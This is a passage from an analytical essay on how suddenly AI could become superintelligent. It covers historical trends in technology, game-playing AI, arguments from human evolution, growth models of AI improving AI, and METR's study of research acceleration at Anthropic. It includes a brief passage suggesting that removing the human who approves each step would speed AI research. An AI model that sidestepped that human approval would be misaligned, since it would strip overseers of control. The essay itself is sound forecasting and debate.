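Progress can also stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues that recent AI growth combines two technologies, larger base models and then training in step-by-step reasoning, and that it will end without new breakthroughs. The paper predicts that gains from reasoning will level off soon, but METR's results from November 2026 do not show this yet.

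### Reasons AI might be an exception

A low base rate of sudden jumps in past technologies would matter less if there were a specific reason to expect one in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines eleven proposed reasons, including the rapid rise of humans compared with other apes and the possibility that AI will improve itself. The group found none of them convincing but considers the question open.

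One proposal is that intelligence depends on a single simple method, so whoever finds it will make most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. It also noted that researchers may already have the method and lack only the computing power to use it fully, in which case progress would probably be gradual. The history of language models since then fits this possibility better than a sudden discovery.

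Another proposal is that once a developer has one AGI, it can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answered that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply works if the previous version was already in wide use. If a company kept several generations of a model private and then released the latest, everyone outside the company would see a jump, even though its staff had seen steady progress.

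AI's uneven abilities could also produce a jump. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, for example, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people usually start using a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did with satellite navigation. But it conceded that some strengths are hard for people to use. A human driver cannot use a computer's reaction speed. An AI's speed may be similarly hard to use in research, where a person who has to approve every step limits how fast the AI can work. Removing the person could then speed up the whole job at once. I find this the most persuasive of the proposals, although AI Impacts considered its reply sufficient.

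The last proposal concerns thresholds in value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets reached 500 metres per second. AI Impacts argued that manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so value for money would rise smoothly even if bullet speed jumped. This argument assumes manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers often do not know which ability their next model will gain, so they cannot adjust their spending this way.

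### From beginner to best human

Whatever the base rate, progress could still seem sudden if the gap between an ordinary person and the best expert is small. AI Impacts (2020) measured how long machines took to cross this gap on several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
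| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, an image-labelling test | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Chess has the best records, and they show nothing unusual in the trend when programs reached human level. Players have Elo ratings, and a 200-point advantage means a player should win about three games in four. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program, rated about 800, to 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list, above any human before or since. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the list's first entry as 1,631, in 1984. The best program therefore gained about 58 points a year until it passed the best humans, and about 47 a year from then until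 2020, when the top rating was 3,558.

At first, progress in Go looks much more sudden than in chess. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warning that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, says that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match to the best. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years, but that covers the whole range from beginner upwards. Over the professional range alone, Go programs still improved much faster than chess programs, which at 58 points a year would take about 12 years to get from a professional's rating of 2,200 to Rybka's level.

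AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs came partly from DeepMind's much larger investment. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) notes that the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while the most Brundage could find for any earlier program was about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Facebook's rival program. AlphaGo's smallest version was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Brundage also cites a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the existing trend to predict superhuman Go in four years and was off by about a year.

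Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo added only "a very small amount of innovation" to earlier AI, yet broke the trend in playing strength. Both accounts can be correct, because AlphaGo was probably not far off trend for the hardware and effort that went into it, but the improvement was sudden in calendar time. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity covers only progress relative to hardware and effort, so it would allow another improvement as sudden as AlphaGo's.

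A jump of that kind requires a rich newcomer to enter a neglected field. Computer Go was cheap enough for one company to multiply the resources behind it many times over. The largest AI training runs already cost enormous sums, so nobody could now do the same for general AI. A company could still do it in a narrower field that few developers have tried.

AI has improved at mathematics almost as fast as it did at Go. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024 and gold in 2025. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026.

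Steady improvement could have produced those two scores. If the odds of solving a problem had doubled every six weeks, the score would have risen from 5% to 97.6% in the same 14 months, and from 10% to 90% in about nine. Any test with a fixed set of problems tends to show a burst of progress in the middle, because scores cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%. The two scores alone do not show whether progress was actually this steady or came in a jump.

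### What a quick passage shows

MIRI argues from such cases that human level is not a natural stopping point, and that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. The first claim is well supported. Chess programs kept improving for years after they surpassed every human player, and nothing about their hardware or training methods limited them to what a human brain can do.

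The time a machine takes to cross the range of human skill is the width of that range divided by the rate of progress, so a quick crossing may mean only that people are close together in skill. Brundage found that extra hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and suggested that humans may occupy a fairly small band of possible skill. Critics of MIRI's conclusion can therefore accept all its examples and still expect smooth progress.

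MIRI also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned Go from scratch and could beat any human after three days. Those three days were a single training run, which depended on decades of research. They would indicate the pace of AI in general only if one run could also take a system from scratch to beyond human level in every other important ability.

So far, machines have surpassed people in one field at a time: chess in 2006, Go in 2017, and many kinds of mathematical problem by 2026. Superintelligence will arrive only when machines surpass people in the fields where they improve most slowly. People may still have little time to react in each field. After reaching professional level, programs took about a dozen years to surpass everyone at chess and about one year at Go.

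## Whether general intelligence has thresholds

The evolution of our own species may give more reason to expect a sudden leap in general ability than the history of technology, which gives little. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans have traveled to the Moon. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced that gap in ability, a modest change to an AI system might produce another. Some thinkers instead hold that there was only one such threshold and that humans have already crossed it, so machines have no higher kind of thinking left to reach.

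### The argument from human evolution

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, observed that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. The full argument has four steps:

1. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 250,000 generations ago, a figure Bostrom gave in a TED talk.
2. Complicated biological mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so 250,000 generations left room only for fairly minor changes to the brain.
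3. Those changes took our ancestors from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles.
4. Minor changes in the design of a mind can therefore bring enormous gains, and AI developers may come across one.

Brain size is the easiest change to measure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he doubts that size explains much. He argues that because selection can enlarge an organ quickly, humans would probably have evolved much faster if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information in the brain.

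Brain size is still useful evidence because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking did little to help survival and reproduction, the brain would shrink to save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that some improvements in the brain's algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful. He also concludes that better thinking did not require exponentially more hardware, since brain size increased only fourfold over five million years of progress.

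Yudkowsky is careful not to claim more than that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and the mathematician John von Neumann, his standard example of an extremely clever person, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

If a threshold depends mainly on size, an AI developer might cross it just by training a bigger version of an existing model. If it depends mainly on algorithms, somebody would first have to find a new idea, though existing computers might then be powerful enough to use it at once.

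### How far apart people are

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and a long empty line to the right. In everyday life, the village idiot and Einstein seem to mark the two ends of the scale. Yudkowsky wrote that they have the same brain parts, and that their brains differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's.

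Bostrom applied this scale to AI in his TED talk. He expected that it would take many years of hard work to get AI to the level of a mouse, many more to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot. A few moments later, AI would pass the physicist Edward Witten. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station", he said, in a passage quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk.

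When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky may have been comparing brain designs, which are nearly the same in any two humans, and Hofstadter may have been comparing achievements. An average person and a chimpanzee both contribute nothing to physics, so by that measure Einstein is much further from the average person than the average person is from a chimpanzee. If both men are right, the human range is another case in which small differences in design go with large differences in results.

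That supports the threshold argument, but it doesn't support Bostrom's timetable, because a small difference between two brains could take engineers decades to reproduce. Language models offer a rough test. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write competent essays and pass many school exams. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. That progress took about three years, which is much longer than a few moments but much shorter than the 49 years chess programs took to go from beginner to superhuman. The test is rough because a system that can prove a new theorem but has trouble learning from experience doesn't fit at any single point on Yudkowsky's line.

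### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that simple changes may have separated humans from chimpanzees, but he denies that we can infer much about AI from this. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, quotes his argument. Chimpanzees did not survive by making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Evolution does not select for skills that will matter only to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that helps the whole group.

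AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can. Christiano expects them to find such changes early, while their systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. AI Impacts infers that someone who had bred animals for human-like success from the start would probably have produced, at some point, creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat worse versions of human abilities.

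Language models have followed much the same course. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt almost any writing task but did many of them badly, and later models improved on the same tasks over several years. Christiano's argument predicts this order, with breadth coming before competence. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that such models get their breadth by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns, and that a method that generalises as deeply as human thought may still be to come. This view is harder to defend now that models prove new theorems, but it remains somewhat plausible because they have difficulty with continual learning.

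Ngo considers Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He doubts that people are as good at spotting simple improvements as the argument requires. For example, AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also leave most of the design of a modern system to the training process. If they train on whatever is easiest to measure, they may miss a valuable skill for much the same reason that evolution did. If an insight arrives late, developers will have more computing power to use with it, so the jump may be larger. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems.

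He also gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. A reply on the Alignment Forum argues that such changes obviously would, because humans did evolve. On this view, the only open question is whether AI developers will overlook similar changes. The record of language models suggests that developers have not overlooked many so far, though nobody knows which ideas they have missed.

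### Whether culture did the work

The argument from evolution also assumes that individual brains account for the gap in achievement. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans succeed because they learn from one another, so that knowledge builds up over generations far beyond what any one person could work out. In one experiment he cites, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but far better on tests of learning from others.

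Henrich also describes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition ate nardoo, an Australian fern, and grew weaker however much they ate. They were as intelligent as anyone else, but they didn't prepare the fern as Aboriginal people did because they didn't know how.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, warns against equating cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. When the gap between humans and chimpanzees is measured by achievements such as the Moon landing, it includes the effect of tools accumulated over thousands of years.

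However, culture can have its own threshold. Ngo cites experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland which suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the skill lasts twice as long on average before somebody copies it wrong.

A simple model shows how this could produce a break. Suppose a group loses every skill that the next generation fails to copy. Each generation also invents two new skills, plus three more for every hundred the group already has, because old skills lead to new ones. If K is the number of skills and p is the share copied correctly, the next generation has pK + 0.03K + 2 skills.

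| Skills copied correctly | Number of skills in the long run |
|---|---|
| 90% | Levels off at about 29 |
| 95% | Levels off at 100 |
| 96% | Levels off at 200 |
| 98% | About 4 million after 1,000 generations, and still growing |

The threshold is at 97%, where invention exactly makes up for forgetting. Individuals just above and just below it differ only slightly in memory, but after a thousand generations their societies would differ in kind.

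If this is what happened to our ancestors, AI may not be able to repeat it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain. Today's language models learn from text that humans built up over centuries, so they start past that threshold. But he also suggests that humans may have only just crossed it. People take years to teach a skill, and do so imperfectly, whereas an AI system could pass on a complete skill by copying it. The first small ability to share knowledge may still have brought most of the benefit, but Yudkowsky offers the printing press as a counterexample, since it came long after speech and writing yet seems to have led to larger gains than either.

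Culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a species needs a certain kind of brain before it has much worth passing on. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, "great as it is, certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found support for this by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, which is roughly what one would expect of a primate brain of that size. Estimates for the chimpanzee cortex are around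 6 or 7 billion. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and has 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cortex.

On her account, humans have a large primate brain made of ordinary parts, with perhaps two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. She gives size a larger role than Yudkowsky does. But the number of neurons cannot fully explain differences in intelligence either. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure, and nobody has shown that pilot whales reason better than people.

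In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind because only humans can reason about relations between relations. A person can match a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes because both pairs are "the same", even though cups don't look like shoes. They argued that animals that passed such tests could be relying on simpler cues, such as how varied the objects looked. Later evidence has made this distinction less clear. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) found that hooded crows passed a version of the matching test after training only on matching individual items.

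Language models have blurred the distinction further. In 2023, Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of a set of analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then altered the problems, for instance by reordering the alphabet, and found that GPT models did much worse while people still did fairly well. Still, GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, so a difference of degree, mainly in size, had produced at least part of an ability that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli had counted as a difference in kind.

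### Whether humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), accepts that there is a great divide between humans and other animals but denies that there is another above us. He calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. A chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, but he does not think it follows that a machine could understand things we never could. If people failed to understand something only because they lacked speed or memory, they could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they still failed, part of the world would have no explanation, and Deutsch considers that idea no better than belief in the supernatural. In his view, a machine could therefore be faster than us or have more memory, but it could not be a quality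 superintelligence, one that carries out intellectual tasks humans in practice cannot.

The idea resembles a result in the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, given the right program and unlimited time and tape. Some very simple systems have this property, including Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules.

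Yudkowsky discusses a similar claim, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, which states that any mind at human level can think about anything thinkable. He objects that this kind of universality is too easy to achieve. Someone who could never learn linear algebra could still simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, given immortality and freedom from boredom. The simulation would understand linear algebra, but the person would not. An immortal mouse would also count as universal in this sense.

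The simulation would also be very slow. If von Neumann's brain performed 10^15 operations a second and the person managed one, simulating a single second of his thought would take about 32 million years. Turing's result assumes unlimited time and storage, but a real mind has limited amounts of both.

This does not refute Deutsch, whose claim is about explanation as well as computation. People invent new concepts, which is more than following rules on a tape. But no theorem, including Turing's, shows that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything. Even if Deutsch is right in principle, a large enough difference in speed or memory might look the same in practice as a difference in kind.

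### When more memory acts like a new ability

Suppose a library holds 50,000 books, and a discovery depends on combining one idea from each of k books. Nobody knows in advance which books matter. A person who reads a book a week for sixty years reads about 3,125 of them, or one-sixteenth of the library. To be sure of making the discovery, a society needs enough readers that, for every possible set of k books, at least one person has read them all. This requires at least 16^k people.

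| Books the discovery draws on | Minimum number of readers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 6 | About 17 million |
| 8 | About 4.3 billion |

With nine books, the minimum is about 69 billion, several times the number of people alive. A single machine that had read and could recall everything would hold every combination. People can understand each of these books, so the machine has no concept that they lack. It differs only in how much it can read and remember, yet it could make discoveries that humanity could not be sure of making even if everyone spent a lifetime reading.

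The example overstates how hard the search is for humans, because people do not search at random. They write summaries and textbooks and talk to colleagues in other fields. Once the machine had found the answer, it might also be able to explain it in a few pages. Deutsch could then correctly say that the answer had been within human understanding, but a society without such a machine might never have made the discovery.

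Extra speed has a similar effect when there is a deadline. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have about 190 years of thinking time in a week. Yudkowsky doubts that speed alone would be enough for superintelligence. As the example of the immortal mouse shows, even unlimited time is of little use to a mind that cannot form the right concepts.

### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power:

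- **Input and output:** AI can take in and produce information much faster than people. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed:** More computing power allows faster thinking, or more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory:** An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and models can already memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from hardware:** A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
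- **Exact copying:** Developers can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause it or restore it from a backup.
- **Shared learning:** Copies can exchange records of their experience. If they are similar enough, they can also share the updates that training makes to their networks.

Deutsch's "faster or more memory" covers the first three, but not copying and shared learning. In the library example, sixteen copies of a system could each read one-sixteenth of the books and then pool their updates, so that every copy had learned from the whole collection. Sixteen people could only tell one another about what they had read. Today's systems cannot fully use this advantage because they have trouble with continual learning. Genewein and colleagues also note that an agent cannot always learn how to act from a record of another agent's experience.

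The DeepMind researchers expect the gap between people and AI to widen as computing power grows, because AI systems benefit more from faster computers than people do. They estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, though they stress that the estimate is uncertain and the trend may not last.

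Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue computation, which works with continuous signals, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that narrow human bandwidth is partly a strength, because people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form abstractions. A machine that can handle every detail may not need them. If so, it could hold all 50,000 books and miss the idea that connects nine of them. Training on human text seems to have given language models many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

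### Whether any intelligence is general

François Chollet and the computer scientist Yann LeCun object to the idea of general intelligence itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that every intelligence is specialised for certain problems, and that the human brain is specialised for living as a human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

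LeCun has made a similar point with a counting argument. A rule that turns 100 yes-or-no inputs into a single yes-or-no answer needs an answer for each of the 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of inputs, so specifying one such rule in full takes about 10^30 bits. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain can be described in 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it can represent only a minute fraction of the possible rules. LeCun's own version used the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve as the inputs, which makes the fraction far smaller.

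Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so an intelligence can fail to learn them and still be general in a useful sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. LeCun's objection, which also applies to Deutsch, was that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

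If humans are specialists, there is more room for superintelligence, because other designs could do well where human brains do badly. Yudkowsky partly agrees with LeCun and Chollet that humans are specialists. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and he thinks that if a true threshold of generality exists, humans are below it. LeCun and Chollet's objection is a bigger problem for the hope, or fear, that one missing component would make a machine good at everything. Without such a component, AI would have to overtake people on one group of tasks after another, as it has so far.

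Yudkowsky suggests one threshold that humans have not reached, because they cannot rewrite their own brains. A mind that could rewrite its own code might give itself new ways of representing any problem it met, including the problem of how to improve itself.

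## Whether AI that improves AI makes progress sudden

AI can improve itself by helping a laboratory write training programs, prepare data and run experiments, even if it never rewrites its own code. The laboratory then gets a better model sooner, and that model helps more. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the mechanism people most often have in mind when they predict a sudden takeoff. The argument was almost entirely theoretical for decades, but in 2026 several organisations tried to measure the loop.

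### The loop with a fixed stock of chips

Good's ultraintelligent machine would improve every part of its successors, including the hardware. Hardware slows this cycle because better chips need factories that take years to build. Most of the current debate is about a version in which the stock of chips stays the same. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this version in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In his description, a laboratory has a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would use that computing power more efficiently for AI research, which would produce still better AI, and the gains would continue over many orders of magnitude before running out.

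"Software" here covers everything that gets more out of the same chips, such as network designs, training methods and ways of preparing data. If a new method lets a laboratory train an equally capable model with half the computing power, the level of its software has doubled. Call that level A. A simple growth model is then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b)

The number a measures how much more research effort speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Each time A doubles, the laboratory can run about twice as many AI researchers on its chips, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^a. But the laboratory has also used up the easier improvements, which divides the pace by 2^b.

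If a − b is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87). If a − b is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Improvement in software | Time if a − b = 0.2 | Time if a − b = 0 | Time if a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (32-fold) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
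| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

At 0.2, the doublings never take more than 7.7 years in total, however many there are. If the calculation is taken literally, the software would become infinitely good by then. In practice, it would reach the limit of what the chips can do, and the loop would stop. If that limit allowed a twentieth doubling, that doubling would take less than four weeks.

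None of these curves contains a jump, but they would be hard to tell apart early. The second doubling takes 10.4 months in the explosive case and 13.8 months in the fading one, a difference that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, the pace also depends on how much of the work they have handed over.

### Abrupt or smooth takeoff

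Yudkowsky thought steady growth was the least likely outcome. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay from his debate with Hanson, he argued that once a mind improves itself, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to keep progress at a pace people could manage. In the growth model, this means a − b must be very close to zero. The model partly supports him, since even a small difference in either direction eventually leads to an explosion or near-stagnation, but with differences as small as those in the table, this takes years. If a − b were 1, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the whole process would be over in two years.

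Hanson replied that people have always used tools to make better tools, without any one group leaving the rest behind. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer systems partly to improve its own work. The laboratory invented the mouse but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson expected an AI project to rely on so many outside ideas and products that its growth would stay tied to everyone else's. The example is weaker than it looks, because Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work of inventing better tools, while the software-only argument concerns AI that does all of that work.

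In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that takeoff would be smooth because AI that is slightly worse at research will exist before AI that is excellent at it. He expected laboratories to use the worse version, so progress would speed up well before full automation. His test for a smooth takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

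Partial automation can still lead to a late burst of progress. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the project goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes a hundred times faster, so the next nine percentage points add far more speed than the first ninety did. Christiano would reply that AI will do those last steps badly before it does them well. That makes the burst less sharp, provided a badly done step is still of some use.

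In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction on which they clearly differed, and found one in whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did reach that standard. The result is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because his probability was about twice Christiano's and the prediction concerned one fast-moving field.

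In November 2026, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By itself, this forecast is about speed. He expects automation to rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labour that goes into AI research, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This is the same compounding process he described in 2018, but sooner and faster. When he said there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth", he was talking about how well people would handle it, not about the shape of the capability curve.

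His forecast is hard to reconcile with his economic test. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and economic growth then surged, there would have been no four-year doubling beforehand. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that AI would have little effect on the economy before superintelligence arrived. So far, AI has begun to speed up research before it can do all of it, as Christiano expected, and world economic growth has hardly changed, as Yudkowsky expected.

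### Whether good ideas run out first

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could sustain growth of this sort, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

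In the growth model, that example supports the opposite conclusion. Over the same decades, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Since that increase in effort was enough to keep the pace steady, a must have been about five times b. If the chips had done the research themselves, so that effort doubled whenever the transistor count did, progress would have accelerated greatly. Ideas always get harder to find, but progress can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

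Thorstad's stronger objection is that better computing does not bring proportionally better thinking. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of rating points a year. If each doubling of software efficiency adds a fixed amount of research ability instead of doubling it, research effort cannot keep up with rising difficulty, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI fades. But doubling efficiency also lets a laboratory run twice as many copies of a model, which doubles the workforce even if each copy is no more capable, though ten researchers working in parallel seldom achieve ten times as much as one.

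Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated the ratio of a to b in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought. The ratio has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and their central estimate was 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%. These percentages depend heavily on their judgment, because the range for the ratio is wide enough to allow either an explosion or a rapid fading of progress.

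MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), also at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research in general could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

### Whether the chips run out first

Erdil's main reason for doubt, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), is that progress in AI requires experiments as well as thinking, so a huge number of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of computing power to test their ideas. Past progress does not settle whether more researchers would be enough without more chips, because laboratories added both at the same time.

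In the growth model, holding experiments fixed can prevent an explosion in software progress. Suppose a is 0.6 when researchers and experiments double together, and b is 0.4. Then a exceeds b by 0.2, and software progress explodes. But if experiments make up 45% of the research input and are held fixed, doubling the researchers counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of effort, so a falls to 0.33. That is 0.07 less than b, so each software doubling takes 5% longer than the last and there is no explosion.

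The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from small models, every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments it can run, and a goes back to 0.6. If it has to test ideas on models as large as its best ones, being able to run more small experiments is of little use. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) used data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether researchers can replace computing power. In the paper's basic model, they largely could. When the model allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could not. The same data therefore support either side, depending on whether the experiments that matter are assumed to grow with frontier models.

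### How far AI speeds up researchers

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that this would raise research output to about 2.8 times its earlier level, the square root of eight, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and the two halves of the job combine in the way economists usually assume.

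The gain in total output hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, and is between 2.7 and 3.1 times in both cases. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time from coding to other tasks, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding became about 23 times faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and coding is only about four times faster. A bigger uncertainty is whether AI writes longer code for the same job. If its code is 1.8 times as long, the gain in total output is closer to two times.

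Research also depends on chips, so a laboratory's research speeds up by less than its researchers' output increases. Kwa used a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. Under this formula, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up research by about 1.8 times, and they would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double its speed.

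### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI improving AI so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes its design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

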